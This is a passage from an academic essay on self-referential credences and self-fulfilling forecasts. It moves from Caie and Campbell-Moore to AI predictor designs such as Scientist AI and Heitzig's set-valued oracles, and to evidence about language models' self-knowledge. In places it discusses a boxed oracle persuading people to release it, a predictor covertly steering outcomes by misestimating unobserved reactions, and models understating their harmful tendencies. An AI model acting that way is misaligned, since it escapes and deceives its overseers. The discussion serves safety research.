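Caie objects that the facts don't stay fixed. At a credence of 1/2, π is false, so the original total error is 0.25. If the reasoner moves to 0.25, π becomes true and her total error rises to 1.125. Caie therefore evaluates each pair of credences only in the world that would result from having them:

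| Credence in π | Credence in "not π" | π | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | true | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | false | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

The pair of credences 1/2 and 1/2 has an error of 0.5, the lowest of any pair that obeys the probability axioms, but the pair 1/2 and 1 has an error of 0.25, the lowest of any pair at all. So if a reasoner should minimise the error her credences would actually have, she should violate the axioms.

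Caie also suggests that a reasoner who can't avoid a Dutch book should minimise her possible losses. If she considers only single tickets, she arrives at the same pair of credences, losing 1/2 on π and nothing on "not π". But someone can also sell her both tickets for 1.5, which together pay only 1. No single set of credences minimises her losses both on each ticket and on the pair.

Campbell-Moore accepts that Caie's accuracy rule has these results, but shows that it also has others that are harder to accept.

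- The rule can require different credences in equivalent sentences. For π and "π or π", the best credences are 1/2 and 0, because a credence of 1/2 in π makes both sentences false. She credits this observation to Benja Fallenstein.
- It can require ignorance about oneself. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is at most 1/2. The best credence in it is 1/2, which makes it true. The reasoner then gives only 1/2 to a correct statement about her own credence.
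- It can recommend a negative credence, unless we rule these out separately. If a sentence is true exactly when its probability is above −1/4 and below 1/2, a credence of −1/4 makes it false and gives an error of only 1/16.

The second result weakens Caie's case in particular. He also objected that the probability axioms conflict with introspection, but his accuracy rule does too.

The recommendation can also depend on how one measures error. Campbell-Moore describes a sentence for which the choice comes down to two pairs of credences, both of which make the sentence true. The first pair gives the sentence 0.5 and its negation 0, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.2. The squared errors add up to 0.25 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second, so squared error favours the second. The absolute errors, which correspond to the average loss on single tickets, add up to 0.5 and 0.6, so absolute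 error favours the first. A reasoner therefore can't always minimise both her squared error and her betting losses.

### Assessing accuracy from one's current credences

Campbell-Moore's preferred reply uses Konek and Levinstein's distinction between the accuracy of adopting a credence and the accuracy of holding it. On their view, credences should fit the world, and changing the world to fit them doesn't make them better. A reasoner should therefore use her current credences to estimate how accurate other credences are.

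Suppose she gives π a credence of 1/3 and "not π" a credence of 2/3. Under Caie's rule, she should move to 1/2 and 1. If she minimizes expected error, calculated in the usual way from her current credences, she should keep them. But that calculation leaves out her knowledge of her own credence. If she knows that her credence in π is 1/3, she knows that π is true, and Campbell-Moore argues that the most accurate credences from her point of view are then 1 and 0.

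She supports this with the example of Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails but also certain that her credence in heads is 1. On the usual calculation, nothing is wrong with Sophie, because her credences obey the probability axioms. To criticise her, we have to use her actual credences to decide which statements about them are true.

This method leads back to a revision sequence. Once the reasoner has moved to 1 and 0, π is false, so she would then judge 0 and 1 to be better. No single credence is best as judged by a reasoner who holds it, but the strong Kleene range is stable. For finite lists that include every sentence their members depend on, Campbell-Moore proves that a fixed point is best as judged by a reasoner who adopts it, if we score its lower ends by counting unsettled sentences as false and its upper ends by counting them as true.

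For credal sets, the corresponding claim is less secure. Every member of a stable set is best according to some member, though perhaps a different one. But these arguments need each state to be best by its own estimate, and no measure that gives a whole set a single error score guarantees this. Campbell-Moore suggests giving each set a set of scores instead, but leaves open what minimising a set of scores would mean.

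Her reply is more persuasive for a reasoner than for a designer. A reasoner forming a belief is trying to find out what is true, whereas a designer who installs a credence in a machine is acting, and may reasonably care about the resulting error. Caie's rule fits the designer's situation better, but the designer would have to add separate requirements to rule out negative credences and different credences in equivalent sentences.

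#### Not betting with one's credences

A reasoner can also escape the Dutch book by setting her prices differently. Campbell-Moore argues that someone who knows that her credence in π is 0 also knows that π is true, so she should pay up to 1 for the ticket. If her credence is at least 1/2, she should pay nothing. She would then buy the ticket at 0.4 exactly when it will pay, so nobody could guarantee her a loss.

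For a machine, this could mean storing a credence in one place and calculating prices from it in another. The separation works only if π depends on the stored credence. If a sentence is true exactly when the machine's fair price for it is below 1/2, no price is correct, and the original problem returns. The same problem arises for a machine whose observers infer its credences from its behaviour. Anyone who defines credence as willingness to bet must reject the separation.

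The method doesn't help a reasoner with the credal set {0, 1} either. A credence of 0 in π leads to a recommended price of 1, and a credence of 1 leads to a recommended price of 0. The set of recommended prices is again {0, 1}, so she still needs a decision rule.

### Indeterminate credences and dilemmas

In her chapter *Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations*, Catrin Campbell-Moore returns to the approach of *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*. Her University of Bristol page dates the chapter to April 2026.

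According to Hughes's summary in *Epistemic Dilemmas*, Campbell-Moore's chapter treats cases where any belief would make itself false as counterparts of the liar paradox, so each solution to the paradox yields its own advice about what to believe. The chapter focuses on the supervaluational solution and concludes that a single probability function is too restrictive to represent a reasoner's beliefs, and that a reasoner should have a set of functions instead. Campbell-Moore suggests that this is close to always suspending judgment in such cases.

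Suspending judgment isn't always safe. Hughes discusses a sentence Φ that amounts to "I don't believe Φ". Someone who suspends judgment on Φ doesn't believe it, so Φ is true, and she can work this out. We can construct a similar problem for a reasoner with a credal set, using a ticket that pays 1 unless every member of her set gives a probability of at least 1/2 to the ticket paying. If her set of probabilities for that outcome is {0, 1}, the ticket pays, but she must refuse it under the worst-case rule. This is a betting version of Spencer's challenge, and credal sets as they stand don't resolve it.

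Hughes reports that Brouwer and Priest regard these cases as genuine dilemmas, in which a person is irrational whatever attitude she takes. In one example, you have compelling evidence that you will win a race, but you know that believing it would make you overconfident and cause you to lose. If you don't believe it, you ignore good evidence, and if you do, you believe something that your evidence shows to be false. This dilemma arises from a single principle, to believe what the evidence supports. Other dilemmas come from two conflicting principles, so one can try to argue that one of them matters more.

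Other philosophers use indeterminacy to avoid the dilemma. Leonard argues that it is indeterminate which attitude you ought to have, while Caie, in earlier work, argued that it is indeterminate which attitude you do have. Caie's proposal is hard to apply to a machine that stores its credence as a definite number. Leonard's can still apply, because the machine may have a definite credence even if it is indeterminate what that credence should be.

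A dilemma doesn't make all the options equally bad. Christensen's *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas* (2021) sets aside self-referential cases and discusses conflicts between ordinary principles. Hughes reports that, in some of those conflicts, Christensen thinks giving up a belief is less bad than keeping it. A designer who accepts the dilemma view could similarly choose the credence with the smallest error, or the act with the smallest possible loss, without calling it fully rational. The view would excuse the machine for violating some requirement, but the designer would still have to decide which violation is least harmful.

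### Deferring to another reasoner

A reasoner often learns by adopting the credences of someone who knows more. Suppose Ann considers Ben an expert. A modest form of deference would require two things of her, for every sentence A:

- on the supposition that Ben's credence in A is at least 1/2, her credence in A is at least 1/2
- on the supposition that Ben's credence in A is not at least 1/2, neither is hers.

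Campbell-Moore shows that nobody can meet both requirements for every sentence of a type-free language. Let B be the sentence "Ben's credence in B is not at least 1/2".

1. Suppose Ann gives B some positive probability. On the supposition that B is true, her credence in B is 1. But B is equivalent to the claim that Ben's credence in B is not at least 1/2, so the second requirement says that her credence must not be at least 1/2.
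2. Suppose she gives B probability 0. She then gives "not B" positive probability, and on that supposition her credence in B is 0. But "not B" is equivalent to the claim that Ben's credence in B is at least 1/2, so the first requirement says that hers must be at least 1/2.

Ann's own credences don't appear in B, so the problem doesn't require her to have a self-model. Ben could be a human supervisor, a more capable machine or Ann's future self. The same argument applies if we replace his credences with objective chances. A designer therefore can't require complete deference, even to a perfect expert. Logical inductors avoid the contradiction because their trust in their later prices is only approximate near a threshold. A designer could also require deference only on sentences that the semantics settles.

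### Revising a self-model on evidence

Learning about the world directly raises a different difficulty. Conditionalization uses the old credence in X given E, which is normally calculated by the ratio formula:

P(X given E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

Campbell-Moore shows that this formula gives the wrong result when X is about the reasoner's own credences. Suppose Suzanne has a credence of 1/2 that a fair coin landed heads, and she is certain that this is her credence. If she learns that it landed heads, she should become certain of heads and certain that she is certain. But before she learned the result, she gave probability 0 to "I am certain of heads", so the formula gives her a new credence in that sentence of 0 divided by 1/2, which is 0.

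No sentence in this example refers to itself. The formula fails because "my credence" in it refers to Suzanne's old credence, which the news has just changed. Campbell-Moore suggests that the formula may still express supposition. On the supposition that the coin landed heads, Suzanne's present credence in heads is 1/2.

Campbell-Moore models learning by changing the weights of the worlds. The reasoner removes the worlds that her evidence rules out and increases the remaining weights proportionally until they add up to 1. She evaluates sentences about her credences only after making this change. After Suzanne learns that the coin landed heads, all her weight is on the heads world, so "I am certain of heads" is true there. The ratio formula for the probability of X given evidence E agrees with this method whenever X doesn't mention probability, even if E does.

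Campbell-Moore defines this method for languages where probability is an operator. We can extend it to self-referential sentences by changing the weights and then repeating the fixed-point construction. The result is sometimes very different from that of the ratio formula.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Alice's company will cancel the position she hopes for. If it keeps the position, her insecure boss will apply his usual rule. The strong Kleene construction determines her credence in three steps.

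1. She won't be promoted in the world where the company cancels the position, which has weight 0.6.
2. Her credence in the promotion therefore can't reach 1/2.
3. So she will be promoted in the other world, and her credence is exactly 0.4.

Alice now learns that the company is keeping the position. The ratio formula gives 0.4/0.4 = 1, so she becomes certain of her promotion. Her boss notices her confidence and doesn't promote her. Repeating the construction with the new weights gives the range [0, 1] instead, because she is back in her original situation.

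The ratio formula would be right if her boss had measured her confidence before the news arrived. A self-model therefore has to record which credence a sentence is about and the time at which the machine holds it. The machine can update in the usual way if the sentence is about a past credence, but it has to repeat the construction if the sentence is about the credence it will have after updating.

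Repeating the construction can make a self-model less definite. Before the news, Alice would pay 0.3 for a ticket on her promotion. Afterwards, under the worst-case rule, she must refuse it at any price, even though the news removed the main obstacle to her promotion.

A range can also stay the same when relevant evidence arrives. Suppose Alice knows that the company is keeping the position, and there is a 10% chance that she will get a new boss who promotes only people whose credence in their own promotion is at least 1/2. The strong Kleene range for her promotion is [0, 1], and it remains [0, 1] if she learns that the new boss is coming. The supervaluational set changes from {0.1, 0.9} to {0, 1}. Before the news, recomputing either value produces the other, but afterward recomputing leaves each value unchanged. A self-model that stores sets of functions can represent this change, while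 one that stores only ranges can't.

A machine could repeat the construction each time it receives evidence, provided the list of sentences is short and the number of worlds is manageable. But the method doesn't cover evidence to which the machine gave probability 0, and in a model with several reasoners it treats all evidence as a public announcement. It also requires evidence to determine which worlds to remove, and an unsettled sentence like π doesn't do that. If a trusted source tells the machine that π is true, the strong Kleene construction doesn't determine which worlds to keep.

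## Predictors that must choose among several self-consistent answers

A machine that only makes forecasts may still have to choose which forecast to announce. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a hospital patient's risk of death. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result. Suppose that announcing 90% would lead the doctors to stop treatment, which would make the chance of death 90%, while announcing 20% would lead them to continue, which would make it 20%. Either forecast would be correct once announced, but the patient is much better off if the model announces 20%.

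Rewarding accuracy may favour the forecast that leads to the worse outcome. A correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 90% forecast and 0.16 for the 20% forecast. A predictor that minimised its expected squared error would announce 90%, because the outcome is easier to predict if the doctors stop treatment.

This is a problem for proposals to make AI safer by building systems that only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system can affect the world through its answers. One of its proposals is to restrict the system to a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. This could prevent the system from talking someone into releasing it, but if the list includes both 20% and 90%, the system still has to choose between them.

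Small choices between self-consistent forecasts can also add up to a large difference. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a number goes up or down by 1 at each step. Its chance of going up equals the announced forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor that always announces 3/4 and one that always announces 1/4 are therefore both perfectly calibrated, but over 100 steps the number rises by an average of 50 with the first and falls by an average of 50 with the second.

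### What the Scientist AI papers propose

The last example comes from work on Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, many of them at the research organisation LawZero, have developed the design in several papers, which treat self-fulfilling forecasts differently.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a pure predictor might effectively choose among self-fulfilling prophecies, and argues that each question must have only one valid answer. One way to ensure this is to ask how likely the event would be if the AI's answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. The correct answer then can't depend on which answer the AI gives.

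The method fails if the AI gives the premise probability 0, because calculating what follows from the premise then means dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem for an agent certain of its own action. With such a premise, any answer would satisfy the training objective, so the AI would again be free to choose among answers, which the question was supposed to prevent. *Superintelligent Agents* therefore recommends rejecting questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises. It also suggests asking a second copy of the system whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm.

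Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer knows the premise is false. Suppose Alice's confidence varies so much that, without a forecast, she has a 30% chance of seeming unconfident when her boss decides whether to promote her. The counterfactual answer is then 30%, but if she reads it and adopts it as her credence, she is certain to be promoted.

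The objection is right about what Alice wants to know, but sometimes the counterfactual answer is the useful one. The doctors need to know how likely the patient is to die if they continue treatment, and a forecast that already includes their reaction to it can't provide that probability.

Heitzig attributes the counterfactual approach to two other papers, but neither proposes the question about a deleted answer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive upper bounds on the probability that an action causes harm from the most pessimistic theories that are still plausible given the data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, do use counterfactual questions, but of a different kind. During training, they ask how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, for several values of q. The answers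 describe how the world would react to each forecast but don't determine which one to announce.

*Safety from Honesty* develops this idea by treating each announced forecast as an intervention, so the predictor considers what the announcement would cause rather than what it would reveal. If the predictor treated its own announcement of 90% as evidence, it might infer that the patient was already very ill, since it normally announces 90% for such patients. Treating the announcement as an intervention avoids this inference. Each question about what would happen after a given announcement then has a single correct answer, even if several announcements would come true.

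A separate program called the scaffold decides what to release. A forecast q is consistent if it satisfies

q = Q(event, if the system announces q)

where Q is the predictor's probability. If several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If the designers count the patient's death as a harm, the scaffold announces 20%.

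If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can choose one that comes as close as possible, but this doesn't help Alice much. Suppose she adopts whatever single number she hears. A forecast below 50% makes her promotion certain, so it is wrong by more than 50 percentage points. A forecast of 50% or more rules out her promotion, so it is wrong by at least 50 points. The scaffold would therefore announce exactly 50%, and she wouldn't get the promotion.

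The scaffold makes the selection visible but doesn't eliminate it. To keep the predictor from making a hidden selection, Bengio and colleagues require that its training never reward it for the effects of its forecasts. They formalise this as a symmetry called consequence-invariance. In the example with the moving number, a predictor with this symmetry can still steer the number towards 0, but it can't steer it towards 10 from both sides, because its bias at each position must mirror its bias at the opposite position. They require the symmetry only of the training process, not of every predictor it produces, and acknowledge that it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

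### Reporting a set instead of a number

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public prediction can be correct even though people react to it. They used Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that at least one such prediction exists if reactions are continuous, but doesn't determine which one to announce if there are several. Heitzig tries to eliminate this choice by announcing a credal set. The proposal still lets predictions influence people, since people consult forecasts in order to act on them.

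The construction starts from a reaction function f, where f(C) is the probability of the event if the predictor announces the set of probabilities C. The baseline, f(∅), is the event's probability if the predictor declines to answer, which Heitzig represents as announcing the empty set.

One might require only that f(C) be a member of C. But if announcing 0.1 or 0.9 would make it come true, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and have no members in common, so there is no smallest set to choose. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always meets it too, and is useless as a forecast. Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition, strong self-consistency:

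C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The definition of strong self-consistency covers every subset C′ because someone who hears a set of probabilities may narrow it down and act on only part of it. However she narrows it, the resulting probability must be in C, and every value in C must result from some way of narrowing C. The empty set counts as a subset, so C always contains the baseline.

To prove that such sets exist, let F(C) be the set of reactions to all the subsets of C. A strongly self-consistent set is a fixed point of F, and F has a smallest fixed point by the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

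1. If C gets larger, it gains subsets, so F(C) either grows or stays the same.
2. Take every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 is one example. Let L contain the numbers that all these sets have in common.
3. L lies inside each of these sets C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), and therefore inside C. Since this is true of all of them, F(L) lies inside L.
4. By step 1, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is itself one of the sets in step 2. L therefore lies inside F(L), and the two are equal.

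Every other fixed point is also among the sets in step 2, so it contains L. Heitzig proposes that the predictor announce L, which f determines uniquely. If the forecast has no effect on the event, L contains only the ordinary probability. The proof doesn't require reactions to be continuous, so the rule also works for Alice's boss, whose reaction has a sharp threshold.

#### A startup with three self-fulfilling forecasts

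In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. Single forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. The values 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, because a predictor that starts near either one and repeatedly announces the probability its last forecast produced will converge to that value. The value 0.8 is unstable, because starting slightly lower eventually leads to 0.1 and starting slightly higher leads to 0.9.

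If the founder hears a range, she reacts to its midpoint, but the uncertainty also pulls her chances towards 0.4, the same value as the baseline. Heitzig computes the least fixed point by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The result covers values from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline is below 0.8 and repeated forecasting from the baseline leads down to 0.1.

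Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all individual forecasts that would come true. For the startup, this set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90, which doesn't favour pessimism but tells the founder much less. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision". The designer still has to make that choice, but does so before the founder asks her question.

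### Computing the set

The construction starts from the empty set and has only finitely many values at each finite stage, but it may never finish. If the values approach a limit without reaching it, the union of all the finite stages omits that limit and may not be a fixed point. Heitzig solves this by requiring the announced set to include its limits. If f is continuous, adding the limits after all the finite stages completes the construction. Otherwise, the construction may have to continue through further infinite stages, as Kripke's sometimes does.

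The calculation is much easier if the predictor announces only intervals and two further conditions hold:

- the probability that follows a single forecast varies continuously with the forecast and never falls as the forecast rises
- announcing a set never produces a probability outside the range of those that its individual members would produce.

One end of the least interval is then the baseline. To find the other end, we announce the baseline as the forecast, then announce the probability that this forecast produces, and repeat until the value settles. The startup example breaks the second condition because uncertainty itself affects the founder. Without that effect, both conditions hold, and the answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

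Heitzig guarantees that the computation ends by rounding each answer outwards to one of finitely many shapes. For a single probability, a precision setting k limits the computation to 4k³ + 1 steps, and announcing the result reproduces it to within 3/k. A precision of 0.01 requires k = 300, which gives a limit of about 108 million steps. This limit is very cautious. If we instead round the ends of the interval outwards to two decimal places, each step must widen the interval by at least 0.01, so it can grow at most 101 times.

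Heitzig's bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of probabilities in the forecast. For two probabilities at a precision of 0.01, the bound is already about two trillion. Each step can also require a lot of computation, because it involves the reactions to all the ways of narrowing the current set. A set of 101 values has more than 10³⁰ subsets, so the method is practical only if reactions depend on something simple, such as the midpoint. The method does avoid searching for a single stable value for each probability, which is PPAD-complete in general.

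### Undermining and self-supporting sentences

Heitzig doesn't discuss the probabilistic liar, but we can apply the rule to it. Let π be true exactly when the credence of someone who hears the forecast is below 1/2. She adopts the midpoint of the announced range. If she hears no forecast, there is a 0.3 chance that her credence is below 1/2, so the baseline is 0.3. The least fixed point takes three stages:

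| Stage | Set | What the next stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0.3} | 1, because adopting 0.3 makes π true |
| 2 | {0.3, 1} | 0, because adopting 1 makes π false |
| 3 | {0, 0.3, 1} | nothing |

The predictor announces {0, 0.3, 1}. The listener adopts the midpoint, 1/2, so π is false, and the set is correct because it contains 0. But if she works this out and changes her credence to 0, π becomes true. The set is still correct, because it contains 1, but her credence is wrong. Strong self-consistency therefore keeps the predictor's report correct without giving the listener a credence that stays accurate once she adopts it.

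Announcing any non-empty set makes π either certain or impossible, so 0.3 is in the set only because it is the baseline. If the baseline were 0 or 1, the answer would be {0, 1}, the same as Campbell-Moore's stable set for π. If the predictor could announce only intervals, the answer would be [0, 1], the same as the strong Kleene range.

The self-supporting sentence gives a different result. Suppose the yoga student also adopts the midpoint of what she hears, and has a 0.3 chance of doing the handstand without a forecast. The construction starts with {0.3}. Adopting 0.3 makes her fail, so the next stage adds 0. She also fails if she hears any non-empty subset of {0, 0.3}, so the construction stops there. She hears {0, 0.3}, adopts 0.15 and fails.

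The even-handed version adds 1, because a forecast of 1 would also come true. She then hears {0, 0.3, 1}, adopts 1/2 and succeeds. So whether she does the handstand depends on which version the designer chooses, although both announcements are strongly self-consistent. The predictor also announces {0, 0.3, 1} for π, so she can't tell from the set alone whether confidence would help or hurt.

Heitzig's reaction function has one advantage in addressing Spencer's challenge to Campbell-Moore about how a reasoner could recognise her own credal set. An event can depend on the whole announced set, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem still guarantees an answer. The ticket discussed earlier pays unless every member of a credal set gives a probability of at least 1/2 to its paying. If that set is the announced one and the baseline is 0.3, the predictor announces {0, 0.3, 1} and the ticket pays. However,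 someone who knows both the set and f can work out that the ticket will pay, and the set doesn't express that certainty.

### Two kinds of least fixed point

Kripke and Heitzig both choose a least fixed point, but with nearly opposite effects. Kripke's is the smallest set of verdicts, so it settles as little as possible, while Heitzig's is the smallest set of possible probabilities, so it rules out as much as possible. For the handstand, Kripke's least fixed point leaves the range [0, 1] open, whereas Heitzig's is {0, 0.3}, which rules out certain success.

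This comparison is ours. Heitzig relates the work to economics, imprecise probability and performative prediction, and doesn't mention Kripke or the logicians' theories of truth and probability.

This difference affects which answer counts as cautious. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that if several predictions are consistent, the system could pick the one that "commits the least about the future". Heitzig calls the smallest set the "least-committal answer". But a smaller set makes a stronger claim about what might happen, and for the handstand it leaves out a forecast that would come true. A designer who wants to follow Kripke's example and leave as much open as possible should choose the greatest fixed point. For the handstand this is {0, 0.3, 1}, which is also the even-handed answer. Heitzig avoids the greatest fixed point because it is usually too wide to be informative.

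### What the rule still depends on

In the Scientist AI design, Heitzig's proposal would give the scaffold a rule for choosing among consistent forecasts. The predictor would estimate f, and a separate search would find the least fixed point. Because the search chooses the answer, developers could train the predictor purely for accuracy, as long as its reward never depends on which fixed point the search finds. But the scaffold in *Safety from Honesty* releases a single number. It would have to release sets instead, and people would need a rule for acting on them. For a set of harm probabilities, Heitzig suggests using the highest value to decide whether to release an output, withhold it or defer the decision.

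This rule is less arbitrary than a reflective oracle's, which can give a program that follows its answer any of three consistent probabilities. But it depends heavily on the baseline. Take the startup again, without the separate effect of uncertainty, and suppose the founder still reacts to the midpoint:

| Baseline | Announced interval | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.10 to 0.79 | about 35% |
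| 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.90 | about 86% |

An error of 0.02 in the estimated baseline can therefore change the startup's chance of success by about 50 percentage points. The baseline may also be hard to define, because declining to answer can influence people too. Investors might take the predictor's silence as bad news.

Another problem is that the predictor observes only the reaction to the answer it announces, not the reactions other answers would have caused. Heitzig lists this as an open question, and Fornasiere and colleagues also regard answering such counterfactual questions accurately as an unsolved problem. In the handstand example, suppose the predictor wrongly estimates that announcing {0.3} would make the student succeed. The construction then goes from {0.3} to {0.3, 1} and stops. The student hears {0.3, 1}, adopts 0.65 and succeeds, as the predictor estimated for that announcement.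 No observation contradicts the false estimate, because the predictor never announces {0.3}.

With the correct estimate, the predictor would have announced {0, 0.3}, and she would have failed. A predictor with a hidden preference for her success could therefore cause it by misestimating a reaction that nobody will observe. The selection rule can't prevent this, because it takes f as given.

A designer could test the estimates by sometimes announcing other answers at random, but in the hospital this would mean announcing 90% for some patients who would live if the doctors heard 20%. Bengio and colleagues suggest the safer method of creating toy situations where forecasts affect outcomes and including the results in the training data. This gives the predictor some evidence about unannounced answers, but only to the extent that people react to real forecasts as they do in the toy situations.

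## Whether trained AI systems meet the problem

Nobody designs the self-model of a large language model. The system learns whatever it can report about its own behaviour in training, so one can doubt that a logician's semantics is relevant to it.

The contradiction about π arises only for a reasoner that obeys the probability axioms and knows its own credences. A sceptic can deny that language models meet either condition. If a model's stated probabilities already break simple rules, there is little point in asking how it should handle a sentence that makes those rules hard to follow. A model that doesn't know its own credences can't derive the contradiction from them.

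### Whether stated probabilities obey the axioms

In 2025 the evidence favoured the sceptic. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, collected 517 uncertain claims, each with a denial, a more specific version and a more general one, and asked seven models for probabilities. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its denial should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 15 percentage points for 46% of the claims it was given. In about a third of cases, it failed to give the more specific claim a lower probability than the original.

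Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the incoherence of 15 models' probabilities by how much a bettor could be certain to win at the stated odds. They asked the models about future stock returns, normally with each question in a separate session. One model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. A bettor who bought a bet on each range and sold a bet on the combined range would profit whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

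Newer models do much better on at least one demanding test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models reports on a claim from sources with known track records, among other tasks. In separate sessions, each model gave the probability that the claim was true, the probability that a certain source was careful, and the probability of the claim supposing that the source was careful or careless. These answers should satisfy the law of total probability:

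P(true) = P(careful) · P(true if careful) + P(careless) · P(true if careless)

Over 90 items, GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities were inconsistent by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models were less consistent. On the hardest type of item, Claude Haiku 5.5's average inconsistency was equivalent to about 19 points for probabilities near 50%. Some of the inconsistency was noise from how the questions were worded, but three of the seven models had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

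The sceptic's first premise is therefore true of some models but nearly false of the best ones, at least on Potash's tasks. Because π makes any fixed credence wrong by at least 50 points, an error of 2 points is too small to hide its effect.

A sceptic might reply that a stated probability is only text, unconnected to anything else the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on medical cases by asking models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate session, asking them to choose an action. If the stated probability captured all the information the model had, also knowing its action would not improve predictions of whether the patient had the condition. Knowing the action did improve them, so the models' decisions drew on information that their stated probabilities left out. For the strongest models, however,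 the improvement was small.

Language models' stated reasons seem less reliable than their stated probabilities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products with four graded attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. But the attribute a language model named as most important was the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time.

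### How ordinary tasks create undermining questions

A language model can meet Alice's problem without any formal language. Suppose a company has an AI agent process invoices and asks it before each batch how likely the finished batch is to contain a mistake. If the agent answers 50% or more, a person checks the batch and corrects every mistake. When a batch is so difficult that the agent is certain to make a mistake, the finished batch contains a mistake exactly when the agent's answer is below 50%, so no answer is accurate.

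The company can avoid this by asking how likely a mistake is if nobody checks the batch. But it has to notice the dependence first, which could be harder in other arrangements. A monitoring system might forecast that an agent will skip a safety step, and the agent might read the forecast and take the step. An agent may also have to predict a copy of itself that is predicting it. Researchers already ask models about such cases. The test questions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) include one about two exact copies playing a prisoner's dilemma.

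Most of these cases are milder than π, because a forecast usually shifts behaviour gradually. But the company's 50% rule is as sharp as the one Alice's boss uses, and automated systems often use such thresholds to decide when to involve a person.

### What models can predict about themselves

The sceptic's second premise is that models don't know their own credences. A model that reasons in writing can clearly know them in one respect, because it can read a number it has just written, much as Alice can read the number on her desk. It is less clear what the model can predict before writing anything.

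*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard experiment, from 2024. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it used information its behaviour didn't reveal. The survey calls the evidence mixed overall. For example, a model's judgments about which sentences are grammatical match its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they match other models' probabilities.

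Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with samples of that behaviour. They had models reason step by step through ethical dilemmas with two options, ten times each, and recorded how often the models chose each option. They then asked the models to predict these choices without reasoning. GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than were the answers it gave when it solved the dilemmas without reasoning. Across four kinds of task, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models did.

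Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a far less favourable result with twelve models and nine behavioural evaluations. One of these measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each of many school and university subjects. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to estimate such rates and checked how well the estimates tracked the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none:

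| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's estimate for AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's estimate for itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
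| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A developer who wants to know how a model will behave would therefore learn more from testing other models than from asking the model itself. Asking models about themselves also made them understate harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points on average compared with the same question about AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

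The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues asked about responses to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict its responses to single prompts, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its estimates of general tendencies hardly improved. An undermining question is about the answer to one prompt, so the more favourable evidence, which concerns single prompts, is more relevant here.

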